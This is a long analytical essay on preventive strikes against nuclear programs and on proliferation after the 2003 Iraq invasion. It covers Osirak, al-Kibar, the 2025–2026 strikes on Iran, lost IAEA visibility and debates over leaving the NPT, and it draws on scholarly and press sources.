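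In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (October 2011), Braut-Hegghammer argues plausibly that Iraq meant to use the reactor to gain experience that it could later use in a larger reactor free of inspection. Israel therefore destroyed a training site for a possible weapons program, which was years away from supplying a bomb.

### How Iraq responded

Braut-Hegghammer interviewed several scientists from the Iraqi program. According to Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, she described Iraq's pursuit of a weapon before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized." In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), she concludes that the attack set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before. In a passage that New Statesman reprinted, she dates the new program to September 1981, when it received its own organization, staff and money and a clear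 mandate from Saddam.

That same month Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979. By Jafar's account, Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off Israel without a deterrent, and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret. Jafar wrote this more than twenty years later, but his release soon after the raid supports it.

Braut-Hegghammer's claim that no weapons program existed before the raid needs some qualification. According to Hamza, Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. The two accounts are compatible if Saddam already wanted a weapon but had not given anyone the means to make one. In that case, the raid strengthened that wish and led him to create an organization that could act on it.

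Iraq also became much harder to monitor. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he reportedly said. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse their plants, hide sources of heat, and build walls that would blow outward in an explosion and leave the frame standing. Foreign governments still had some information about the program. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989) relayed a report from Israeli sources that Iraq had begun a secret crash program after the raid. But inspectors were shocked by the scale of what they found in 1991.

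Writers often support the claim that the raid backfired with figures for how much the program grew. The figures differ, and several lead back to one man:

- Reiter reports growth from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. He cites Hamza's appearance on CNN in 2003 and Jafar's memoir.
- History News Network gives 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years of the raid, which is Hamza's estimate, and also puts the cost at about $10 billion.
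- +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes a figure of 5,000 people from Bob Woodward's book *State of Denial*.

Hamza is an unreliable source. Reiter notes that Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil called him a "professional liar," and that David Albright, a former inspector who had written with Hamza, decided that Hamza exaggerated. The program undoubtedly grew many times over, but the exact multiple is unreliable. The growth also had causes other than the raid. Fields describes progress as fitful until 1987, and by then Iraq had spent seven years at war with Iran, whose own nuclear work worried Saddam's government.

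### Whether the raid bought time

In an August 1981 assessment, the State Department judged that Israel's raid on Iraq's nuclear reactor had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in a weapon, as quoted in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), the CIA called the raid a significant setback that probably had not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

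In 2004, Tamsett made the best case for the raid. He argued that without Osirak, Iraq had to give up plutonium and learn to enrich uranium, which caused supply and engineering problems it had not solved by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was the slower and harder route. According to the Iraq Survey Group's report, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2005), the loss of the reactor pushed Iraq into secret enrichment by the mid-1980s.

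Reiter replies that Osirak would not have given Iraq much plutonium anyway, because France would have noticed and cut off the fuel. He adds that in 1991 Iraqi scientists still had not solved several problems in designing the bomb. They would have faced these problems with either plutonium or enriched uranium, so Iraq would probably not have had a weapon by then even if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

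A simple calculation shows what each side has to prove. Suppose a program has W years of work left at its current level of effort. A strike adds D years of work, and the government then multiplies its effort by k. It finishes in

(W + D) ÷ k years

A strike delays a weapons program only if it increases the remaining work by a larger factor than the government then increases its effort. Suppose a program has ten years of work left at its current level of effort, and a strike adds another ten. A government that tripled its effort would finish in 6.7 years, sooner than if nobody had attacked. A government that raised its effort by half would need 13.3 years.

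Tamsett's argument is about D, whereas the argument that the raid backfired is about k. Iraq was putting so little effort into its program before the raid that W must have been very large, and the program might never have finished. Braut-Hegghammer is therefore probably right that the raid increased the long-term danger. However, Saddam might have put more effort into the program during the war with Iran even without the raid, and in that case being forced onto a harder technical route would have delayed him.

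The value of any delay also depended on later events. Jafar estimated in 1990 that Iraq would have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. It never did, because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the National Security Council staff, credits the raid with keeping Iraq from having a bomb by then. Israel could not have counted on the invasion of Kuwait, and without it the raid would now look much worse.

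### Why Syria did not rebuild

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. The following April, American officials said it had been a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help to make plutonium. Syria denied this, cleared the site and let the IAEA visit once, in June 2008. Inspectors found traces of uranium there, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

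Nobody has found evidence that Syria replaced it. Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests why Syria might behave differently from Iraq. She proposes that the effect of a strike depends on how far the target has come:

- A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find another supplier.
- A state partway to making its own nuclear material may either give up or try harder, so the results are mixed.
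- A state that can already produce the material can rebuild quickly, and officials who have invested in the program will press for it. A strike may speed up its work.

Syria had little nuclear infrastructure and depended on North Korea for the reactor design and much of the expertise. Iraq's program was also at an early stage in 1981, but Iraq had oil money, a core of trained physicists and European companies willing to sell it equipment.

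Israel may also have helped by not publicly admitting the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid retaliating or promising to rebuild. Syria lost nearly all its nuclear capability, and Assad's government never regained it. This long-term result is hard to attribute to the raid, because civil war broke out in 2011 and Assad soon lost control of the area around the site. It is also unknown whether he still wanted a bomb after 2007. Outsiders lost little visibility into the program, because Syria had never declared the reactor.

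### Sixteen attacks compared

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007, beginning with Allied raids on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway. It assessed whether each attack had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb, and compared peacetime attacks with wartime ones.

Kreps and Fuhrmann found that peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks were less effective, either because the operation failed or because the attacker did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, coalition aircraft left much of Iraq's program intact because planners did not know about it. Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that attacks worked best when the target was still far from a weapon, which is when international law supports them least. They judged that many of the conditions behind past successes were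 missing in Iran.

The peacetime result depends on a few attacks, including the two Israeli raids, so it cannot settle the argument over Osirak. The study also measures delay, and an attack can delay a program while making the government more determined or secretive.

Another difficulty is that states do not choose their targets at random. In a 2010 statistical study, the same two scholars found that between 1941 and 2000 governments were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another country's nuclear facilities when the two countries had already fought each other, when their foreign policies diverged and when the country with the program was highly autocratic. A state with a violent enemy has stronger reasons than most to want a bomb, even if nobody attacks its reactors. If it tries harder to build one after a strike, the old rivalry may be part of the reason.

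Such attacks are also rare. Braut-Hegghammer observes that governments have often considered them but have usually struck enemies suspected of wanting the option of a bomb rather than those close to having one. Iran was an unusual target in 2025 because it could already enrich uranium almost to weapons grade. Braut-Hegghammer had warned in 2011 that attacking such a state could speed up its path to a bomb.

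### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June with attacks on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, Iran's main sites for enriching and processing uranium, and the fighting stopped two days later. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of the country's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan that Iran had only just declared.

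Governments disagreed about whether there was a weapons program to strike. Israel said it had evidence of recent work on bomb parts. This contradicted the American assessment from March, but President Trump said his director of national intelligence was wrong. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said during the fighting that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to make a weapon.

Ray Takeyh, an Iran specialist, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* (2026) that Khamenei kept enlarging the nuclear program but never decided to build a bomb, even when the Revolutionary Guards pressed for a change of doctrine. In Takeyh's view, Khamenei knew that foreign spies had penetrated his government too deeply for him to build one in secret. Khamenei also seems to have believed that nobody would attack Iran's own territory.

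The public evidence supports the American agencies' assessment better than Israel's claim, which outsiders have not been able to check. But everyone agreed that Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which none of its civilian reactors required. Strikes justified by the charge that Iran was assembling a bomb were probably mistaken, but they did hit a real ability to assemble one quickly. Iraq in 2003, by contrast, had neither a weapon nor the means to make one.

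Estimates of the delay were modest. Rasanah's *Iran's War Doctrine After the 2025 Conflict With Israel*, from a research institute in Saudi Arabia, puts it at months, possibly two years, and notes that Iran kept its technical knowledge and enriched uranium. The Trump administration heavily emphasized the destruction of a plant at Isfahan that had equipment for turning uranium into metal, a necessary step in making a bomb's core. In a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *Bombing Iran's bomb*, the physicist James Acton replied that producing uranium metal is not particularly difficult.

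Iranian officials had warned beforehand that an attack would change their policy. Salesio Schiavi (2025), writing two months before the strikes, described a strategy in which Iran presented a bomb as something it would build only if its nuclear sites or the regime's survival came under attack. This was meant to make its enemies cautious without committing Iran to anything. After Trump threatened to bomb the country, a senior official said that Iran "would be forced" to reconsider its position, according to Ifri, a French research institute. Iran's warnings did not prevent the attack. There is no public evidence that Iran has acted on them, but such evidence has become much harder to find since June 2025.

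Some officials did become more open about wanting a bomb. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (2026), from the Israeli research institute INSS, cites an October 2025 television interview with Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei. Shamkhani said that if he could go back to his time as defense minister, he would support developing a nuclear bomb, and that the June war had shown Iran should have had one. The stolen archive suggests that he did support it at the time, because he sat on the committee that approved the Amad Plan. His remark is therefore weak evidence that the strikes changed his mind, but it shows that a senior figure now felt free to say this on Iranian television.

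### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei and other senior officials. According to the Stimson Center, Trump's stated aims included preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon, destroying Iran's missiles and navy, weakening its allies in the region and overthrowing its government or at least its leaders. He presented the attack as a response to Iran's refusal, over three rounds of talks, to give up its nuclear ambitions. Grossi and the Pentagon later played down the nuclear justification.

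The targets also suggest wider aims, since they included the Revolutionary Guards' command posts, air defenses, missile launch sites and airfields. According to Takeyh, Israeli officials expected Iran to build a bomb only after it had rebuilt its conventional defenses, so they wanted to destroy those defenses every time Iran restored them. They call this "mowing the grass." He adds that huge protests in January had led many people in Washington and Israel to think one push would bring down the government, but it survived.

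An attacker that is willing to strike repeatedly can set a program back each time, so the delay may last as long as the attacks do. But the attacker must keep finding the right targets, and Braut-Hegghammer doubted in 2011 that repeated strikes could be a lasting solution. The war also removed Khamenei, who, by Takeyh's account, had refused for years to order a bomb. Takeyh expects Khamenei's successors to keep wanting nuclear weapons.

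In mid-June 2026 Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum setting out, in principle, how to end the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported on 24 June that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead and was working out the arrangements. Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites.

### What inspectors no longer know

The IAEA sent its member states a confidential report on 13 November 2026. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes its contents:

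- The agency cannot verify what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Under its own guidelines it should check such material every month. Grossi has said that this amount could be enough for as many as ten bombs.
- The Bushehr power plant is the only nuclear facility that inspectors have visited since June 2025. They were last there from 12 to 15 September 2026.
- The agency does not know exactly where the newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran had told the agency about the plant shortly before the 2025 war, and inspectors were to visit it on the day the bombing began.

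The figure of 440.9 kilograms is an estimate for 13 June 2025, the first day of the strikes. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) notes that the agency cannot establish how much uranium Iran now has, what form it is in or where it is. Some may lie under rubble, and Iran may have moved some to secret sites.

Before the strikes, inspectors could at least regularly measure Iran's stock of material that could make several bombs. Outsiders now know less about that stock than they did when American agencies were reporting that Iran was not building a bomb. The attacks caused most of this loss, and both wars probably contributed. Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026) reports that Grossi complained in September 2026 of having had virtually no access to Iran's facilities for six months, a period that began shortly after the second war did.

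Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities again. It also complained that the United States had offered up to $20 million for information about the program, and it asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. Saddam had also worried that inspectors would help American bombers find their targets. Iran's fear has an obvious basis, since its enemies have bombed sites that it had declared. But a government that was moving its uranium to a secret plant could use the same fear as an excuse. Iran says it will resume full inspections when conditions allow.

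At a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 7 December the head of Iran's nuclear agency, Mohammad Eslami, said that no IAEA inspectors were in the country, that the new leader had not authorized talks and that Iranian experts could rebuild the damaged sites (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

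### The debate over leaving the treaty

Iran could end its duty to accept inspections by leaving the NPT, as North Korea did in 2003. On 20 September 2026 a lawmaker, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw. According to the Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026), he argued that after two attacks on the country, membership brought Iran nothing but harm. Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026) reports that later that month the deputy speaker of parliament, Ali Nikzad, said parliament would consider withdrawing.

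Another member of parliament, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, opposed the proposal. He said Iran would not leave the treaty because more senior officials had directed otherwise. He thought Iran should withdraw only once it has a nuclear weapon, and that even discussing withdrawal could be harmful. His argument resembles the advice Jafar gave Saddam in 1981. Leaving the treaty would signal to Iran's enemies that it had decided to build a bomb, at a time when it had none and could not protect its sites. By staying in and keeping inspectors out, Iran gets most of the secrecy of withdrawal without sending that signal.

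Pressure in Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has continued. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) reported in November that calls to withdraw were now also coming from the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader. Three days later, a senior lawmaker called withdrawal a "serious national demand," according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). Both reports come from state media, which may be promoting withdrawal mainly to gain leverage over Western governments. Iranian lawmakers have threatened to leave the treaty many times before.

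Zamirirad's *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel* (2026), a paper for a German research institute, describes a shift in Iran's doctrine from calculated latency to calculated ambiguity. Under the older policy of hedging, Iran let inspectors measure its uranium, so everyone could see how close it was to a bomb. Ambiguity depends on other governments not knowing. Arab News' *Iran turning nuclear ambiguity into a wartime weapon* gives the Isfahan site as an example, because the IAEA cannot say whether it is a working plant or an empty hall.

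Iran may not have planned this ambiguity. A government that only wanted to protect its uranium from the next air raid would also hide it and keep inspectors away. Ambiguity deters some attackers in Baliga and Sjöström's model, but it makes a preventive war more likely in Debs and Monteiro's. For Iran, the risk of war seems to outweigh the deterrence, because the United States and Israel have already shown that they will attack it, and neither believes that it has a finished weapon.

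The table compares Iran with the earlier cases.

| Case | Will to build | Capability | Visibility | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq after 1981 | Stronger | Slightly reduced | Greatly reduced | Disputed |
| Syria after 2007 | Unknown | Almost eliminated | Slightly reduced | Lasting, partly because of civil war |
| Iran after 2025 and 2026 | Probably stronger, with no known order to build | Greatly reduced for enrichment, but the uranium may survive | Greatly reduced | Months to two years from the 2025 strikes; unknown since the second war |

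Iran's current position resembles Iraq's in the early 1980s, except that Iran is more capable. Saddam's scientists took most of a decade to learn to enrich uranium. Iran has known how for years, and if it can recover its uranium enriched to 60 percent, it has already done most of the enrichment needed for a weapon.

### Hiding as a route to the bomb

*Seeking the Bomb* (2022), by the political scientist Vipin Narang, classifies the ways states have sought nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) summarizes three of them: hedging, sprinting and hiding. A state that sprints races for the bomb openly. A state that hides works in secret and hopes to reveal a finished weapon, though secrecy does not guarantee success. Narang also includes sheltered pursuit, in which a powerful ally protects a state while it builds.

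Hiding has the worst record. Narang counts only South Africa as having built a bomb this way. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Taiwan all tried to hide their programs and failed, so hiders have succeeded at most one time in five. The count may slightly overstate how often foreign intelligence services find hidden programs, since a state that hid a program and quietly gave it up might never appear in it. But a secret program usually takes many years and has to stay undetected the whole time.

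States change strategies when they think their chances of discovery have changed. Iran hid its work until 2003 and then hedged until 2025, keeping the option to build a weapon without building one. If its leaders now conclude that hedging invites attack, hiding is their main alternative, because no ally is willing to shelter them and they would be bombed if they raced openly to build a weapon.

Takeyh expects Iran to stop building large plants under mountains, which take years to dig and which American bombs have reached, and to set up many small workshops with advanced centrifuges instead. If an enemy had a 90 percent chance of finding each workshop, independently of the others, it would have a 35 percent chance of finding all of them if there were ten, and a 12 percent chance if there were twenty. In practice the chances would not be independent, because the workshops would need the same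 uranium gas, spare parts and small group of experts, so one spy or one intercepted shipment could expose many of them. Takeyh's forecast also depends on Iran being able to deal with the foreign spies in its government, which it has failed to do so far.

New technology could also make secret programs harder to find. Allison and Herzog think detection still has the advantage over concealment, and their model starts with illustrative scores of 50 for detection and 20 for concealment. Concealment then improves quickly, as artificial intelligence and 3D printing replace scarce experts and conspicuous factories. Detection improves in occasional jumps, as it did after inspectors uncovered Iraq's program in 1991. Under some assumptions, concealment overtakes detection. The model can't show whether this will happen, but it gives a reason not to assume the past failure rate will continue.

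A government that expects to be attacked anyway may build a weapon even if its chance of success is poor. In the earlier example, lowering the government's chance of finishing undetected to one in five gives it good reason not to build, unless it puts the chance of being attacked without a weapons program above about 25 percent. Iran's enemies attacked it twice in nine months, although American intelligence agencies had found no decision to build a bomb.

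## Did the invasion spread or check weapons programs in other states?

People argue about Libya, North Korea and Iran because all three visibly changed course in 2003. A general lesson from Iraq should also have affected governments that had no weapons program in 2003, or had one that few outsiders knew about. Fewer governments should have started programs afterward if the invasion frightened them, and more if it convinced them that they needed a bomb.

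### Counting the programs

*When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons program since the late 1930s. Seventeen of them launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver.

The political scientist Christopher Way compiled a similar list that runs to 2009. He counts a state as pursuing weapons once it takes an important step toward them, such as a decision by cabinet-level officials or work on technology that has no other use. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, draws on Way's list to name the states that pursued nuclear weapons from 1954 on. He also counts 17 countries, though not the same ones as Bleek, who starts earlier.

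By March 2003, only four of Miller's 17 states were still trying to build nuclear weapons. China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan already had them, and South Africa had built a few and dismantled them. Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Iraq, South Korea and Taiwan had stopped trying.

| State | Position in March 2003 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Libya | Buying an enrichment plant from A. Q. Khan | Gave up its program in December 2003 |
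| Iran | Designing a warhead and learning to enrich uranium | Halted organized weapons work in late 2003 but kept the option |
| North Korea | Separating plutonium, by its own account | Tested a nuclear device in October 2006 |
| Syria | Building a secret reactor, begun in about 2001 according to American officials | Lost the reactor to Israeli bombing in 2007 |

All 17 states began their programs before the invasion. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) extends Bleek's data to 2023. The organization's overview, *Nuclear Weapons*, finds that in recent years only Iran has pursued a bomb and only Syria has considered one. Researchers therefore know of no state that launched its first nuclear weapons program in the twenty years after the invasion.

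The totals depend on definitions. Way counts Syria as pursuing nuclear weapons, while Our World in Data counts it only as considering them. Our World in Data also counts a state as pursuing weapons if it has an active program to become able to build them on short notice. Iran's hedging fits that description, which helps explain why Iran is still listed as pursuing weapons long after American intelligence agencies concluded that it had halted its weapons work. Neither list covers chemical or biological programs, which are easier to hide.

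### The wave that did not come

In February 2003 CIA director George Tenet told the Senate that the domino theory of the twenty-first century might well be nuclear. He was thinking mainly of North Korea and new suppliers of nuclear technology, rather than the coming war. In December 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general warned of a "cascade of proliferation." Critics of the invasion argued that other governments would learn from it to arm themselves, while supporters expected the reverse. John Bolton said in April 2003 that he hoped other governments would learn from Iraq that seeking WMD was not in their interest.

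The count contradicts the forecast of a wave, but it does not prove Bolton right, because new programs were already rare. Only two of the 17 states, Iran in the mid-1980s and Syria in about 2000, began programs in the twenty years before the invasion. If new programs had kept starting at random at that average rate, there would have been a 14 percent chance of seeing none in the next twenty years. If the invasion had tripled the rate, that chance would have been about one in 400. The record therefore rules out a large wave, but it is consistent with either a modest deterrent effect or no effect.

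The decline also began long before 2003. In the late 1970s more than a dozen countries were considering or pursuing nuclear weapons, according to Our World in Data, and almost all of them stopped. American pressure was one reason. Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to import plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium in the 1970s, and Miller finds that the United States at least partly succeeded in blocking the sale or tightening safeguards in every case. He calls the fear of nuclear dominoes a self-defeating prophecy, because governments that expected proliferation to spread worked to prevent it. The forecasters of 2003 may have been wrong partly because officials shared their fears and acted on them.

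Instead of starting a weapons program in response to the invasion of Iraq, a government could have built power reactors and trained engineers in case it wanted a bomb later. Interest in nuclear energy grew in the Middle East, but the historical record gives little support to the analysts who took this as the start of an arms race. Miller lists 28 countries that built or inherited power reactors and never pursued weapons. An energy program came before a weapons program in only five countries, and only Argentina had a working power reactor before its weapons program began. He argues that reactors attract spies and inspectors, and that they make a country more vulnerable to sanctions because they usually depend on foreign fuel. A government that had learned from Iraq to build a bomb in secret would have had good reason to avoid a large civilian program.

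### States that leave no trace

A list of weapons programs omits those that governments decided not to start. Some leader may have been considering nuclear weapons in 2003 and dropped the idea after watching American troops enter Baghdad, and the only record might be a few pages in a closed archive.

Miller made this argument about sanctions in an earlier article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, and the United States began to impose them regularly on states that sought nuclear weapons. Sanctions have not stopped programs that were already under way, but Miller finds that they deterred other states from starting, which helped lower the rate of new programs. Studying only the states under sanctions makes sanctions look less effective than they are, because it leaves out the states that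 gave in to the threat.

The earlier inequality shows how this happens. Suppose ten governments differ only in B, their gain from building, which is 4 for the first, 8 for the second, and so on up to 40. If the penalty for building is 10.8, eight of them build. If a stronger threat raises the penalty to 25.8, four build. The stronger threat has prevented four of the eight programs, but observers see only the four governments that still build. These have the strongest motives and are also the least likely to yield once they have started.

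In a discussion of Miller's later book on ISSF, an international security forum, Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on American sanctions since the mid-1970s convincing and well supported. His argument also fits Libya, Iran, North Korea and Syria. All four were under American sanctions by 2003, so the threat of new ones had less force than it would have had against a country that traded freely with the United States. Persuading such a government requires an offer as well as a threat. Miller (2019) recommended that sanctions relief be prompt and meaningful, and that negotiators sometimes put the nuclear issue ahead of other disputes, as the United States eventually did with Libya.

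The same reasoning gives weaker support to the claim that the invasion had hidden successes. Miller expects sanctions to discourage weapons programs, whereas the invasion could have either discouraged or encouraged them. A government that it persuaded to start a well-hidden program would be missing from the lists of known programs, just like one that it frightened off. Most governments also had no interest in a bomb before 2003, so their restraint afterward is not evidence that the invasion deterred them.

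Several kinds of evidence could reveal some of the missing cases:

- Records of internal debates. Bleek's figures imply that 14 countries explored a weapons program without launching one. Similar records from 2003 would show whether anyone in the room mentioned Iraq.
- Suppliers' order books. A customer of Khan's who canceled an order in the spring of 2003, before the seizure of the BBC China exposed his network, would be strong evidence of fear.
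- Comparisons between states. If fear of invasion mattered, governments hostile to Washington should have cut back suspicious purchases more than governments under American protection did.

Evidence that a state has secretly started a weapons program tends to emerge with time. North Korea began building its plutonium reactor in about 1980. According to Miller, American intelligence noticed the construction in 1982, realized in 1984 that the reactor was well suited to making plutonium, and became convinced only in 1989 that North Korea wanted weapons. Syria's reactor stayed secret for about six years. A program that began in 2004 would probably have been discovered by now, although one that began in 2022 might not have been. Small centrifuge plants are harder to find than reactors, and most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

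### A Norwegian comparison of the three cases

*Possible effects of the 2003 invasion of Iraq on the nuclear programs* (Kraglund 2014) assesses the invasion's effect on the programs of Libya, Iran and North Korea. Kraglund wrote it as a master's thesis at the University of Nordland, and it was published by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, where he had worked with nuclear specialists. He followed the three programs from 2000 to 2013 and compared the changes before the invasion with those after it. He also weighed the invasion's influence against that of sanctions, each state's access to nuclear technology, and its national strategy and foreign policy. His main framework was realism, which explains states' actions by their need for security and power more than by their domestic politics.

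| State | Decision | Main causes, according to Kraglund |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Suspending enrichment and accepting wider inspections in 2003 | Primarily the invasion; also the threat of sanctions and the belief that the suspension would be temporary |
| North Korea | Leaving the NPT | Pressure from the approaching invasion, the collapse of the Agreed Framework and the Bush administration's approach |
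| North Korea | Developing nuclear weapons | A strategy of using the program to start negotiations and win rewards |
| Libya | Ending its program | Sanctions, the exposure of Khan's network, the Lockerbie talks and the realization that the regime could stay in power |

The invasion was thus the main cause in only one of the three countries, Iran. Even that finding is about how Iran handled enrichment and inspections. Kraglund was reluctant to call Iran's effort a weapons program, and he wrote years before Israel revealed the archive on the Amad Plan.

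The result for Iran also depends on a very broad definition of "the invasion." Kraglund includes the fear of an American attack, the fear of regime change, and the presence of American troops in Iraq, Afghanistan and South Korea. He also includes the removal of the Taliban and Saddam, which made Iran safer. Either fear or relief could have led Iran to stop, but they imply opposite lessons. If Iran stopped out of relief, the effect would not extend to a country that had never feared Iraq. Kraglund acknowledges that some of his variables overlap and that he may have missed others.

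His choice of cases raises the selection problem again, because he picked three states whose programs changed in 2003 and none that saw the same war and carried on. Syria was the obvious one to add. Bolton had named it along with Libya in his May 2002 speech about countries "beyond the axis of evil," and American forces in Iraq had reached its border by April 2003, yet it kept building its reactor for four more years. Syria's president either did not fear an invasion enough to stop or trusted that nobody would find the reactor.

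### What a long occupation does to the next threat

The invasion may have frightened other governments less as the occupation went on. Wars use up troops, money and public patience, so a country still fighting one is less likely to start another, an effect political scientists call war exhaustion.

Exhaustion weakens deterrence even if it makes every kind of attack less likely. In the first row of the earlier table, the penalty for building is 25.8, which is more than the benefit of 15, so the government abstains. If exhaustion halves every chance of attack in that row, including the chance of a mistaken strike, the penalty falls to 12.9 and the government builds.

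In *Arms Negotiation, War Exhaustion, and the Credibility of Preventive War*, William Spaniel (2015) argues that the more serious problem arises when everyone expects the exhaustion to pass. He begins with a state that could never be attacked for building weapons. Its opponent can offer concessions in exchange for not building, and both gain from the bargain. If the opponent instead cannot fight now but will be able to later, the bargain fails. Once the opponent recovers, the state can no longer build safely, so the opponent has no reason to keep making concessions. The state foresees this and builds before the opponent recovers.

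Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bomb takes no time to build, costs a state 60 and is worth 10 a year for 20 years, for a net gain of 140. The state's opponent loses whatever the state gains from the bomb. If an attack will never be possible, any payment between 7 and 10 a year leaves both sides better off than a bomb would. If the opponent will recover in five years and then stop paying, it has to offer more than 28 a year until then to make a deal worth more than the bomb. If it can offer at most 20 a year, no deal is possible.

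Spaniel applies this argument to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949. Americans were tired of war after 1945 and would not have attacked to stop the Soviet program. But Soviet leaders worried that the United States would be more willing to fight later, so they built the bomb at enormous cost to a ruined economy.

The model assumes that both sides know each other's costs and can see whether the weaker one is building. It also assumes that the state can finish building before its opponent recovers, and that the opponent cannot commit to keep paying.

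American policy after 2004 partly fits the argument. The United States had well over 100,000 troops in Iraq when Iran resumed enrichment in January 2006 and when North Korea tested a nuclear device that October, and it attacked neither country. North Korea fits Spaniel's theory better because it already had the plutonium and could finish quickly. Iran, which needed years to enrich enough uranium, used the time to build up its centrifuges but apparently did not restart organized weapons work.

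The theory also depends on a period in which no preventive attack is believable, but a country exhausted by an occupation can still launch air strikes. In the late 1940s the United States had no good way to find and destroy Soviet nuclear plants from the air, so a preventive attack would have meant a full-scale war. Sixty years later it could have bombed Natanz without sending ground troops into Iran. Israel, which had no troops tied down in Iraq, destroyed the Syrian reactor in 2007, at the height of the American troop surge in Iraq.

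President Bush had turned down an Israeli request that the United States bomb that reactor. He later wrote that he could not justify an attack unless his intelligence agencies would say the reactor was part of a weapons program, and they would not. This suggests that the Iraq failure made him cautious about evidence, in addition to leaving him short of troops. A shortage of troops protects states whether or not they are building weapons, but a demand for better proof gives more protection to those that are not, because it makes another mistaken strike less likely. That demand could have undone some of the damage that the invasion did to the belief that it is safe not to build weapons.

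American politicians did not stop threatening preventive attacks for long. In September 2015 Hillary Clinton, then running for president, said she would not hesitate to use force if Iran tried to get a nuclear weapon. The idea of a preventive attack drew almost no reaction from other politicians or commentators, according to Military Strategy Magazine. Any relief from the threat of American attack that the occupation gave other states was therefore partial, and it had ended by June 2025 at the latest, when the United States bombed Iran.

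### What American allies say about their own bombs

Some of the governments that now talk most openly about nuclear weapons are friends of the United States, which has little reason to invade them over a weapons program. They worry instead about a neighbor that is or might become nuclear-armed, and about whether the United States would defend them.

South Koreans have favored a nuclear bomb of their own for years. In a survey that the Asan Institute, a research organization in Seoul, published in April 2025, 76.2 percent supported building one, the highest share since the institute began asking in 2010. The survey came out weeks before Israel and the United States bombed Iran, so the strikes cannot explain the result. Respondents also risked nothing by saying yes. South Korea depends on nuclear power and imports enriched uranium for its reactors, which gives its suppliers the kind of leverage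 that Miller describes.

Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that his country should look into options involving nuclear weapons. He was responding to Russia's war in Ukraine and to doubts about American protection under President Trump. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, complained in 2019 that other states had nuclear missiles while Turkey was told it could not have them. Both statements came before the strikes on Iran, and neither leader relied on the example of Iraq.

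Saudi Arabia's position depends most on Iran. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible, and he repeated this in 2023. The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 could therefore affect Saudi policy in opposite ways, since they made an Iranian bomb less likely in the short run but perhaps more likely later. In September 2025, about a week after Israel bombed Qatar, another American partner in the Gulf, Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defense agreement with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. Public statements have left unclear whether the agreement covers those weapons, which would give Saudi Arabia some of the protection of a bomb without having to build one.

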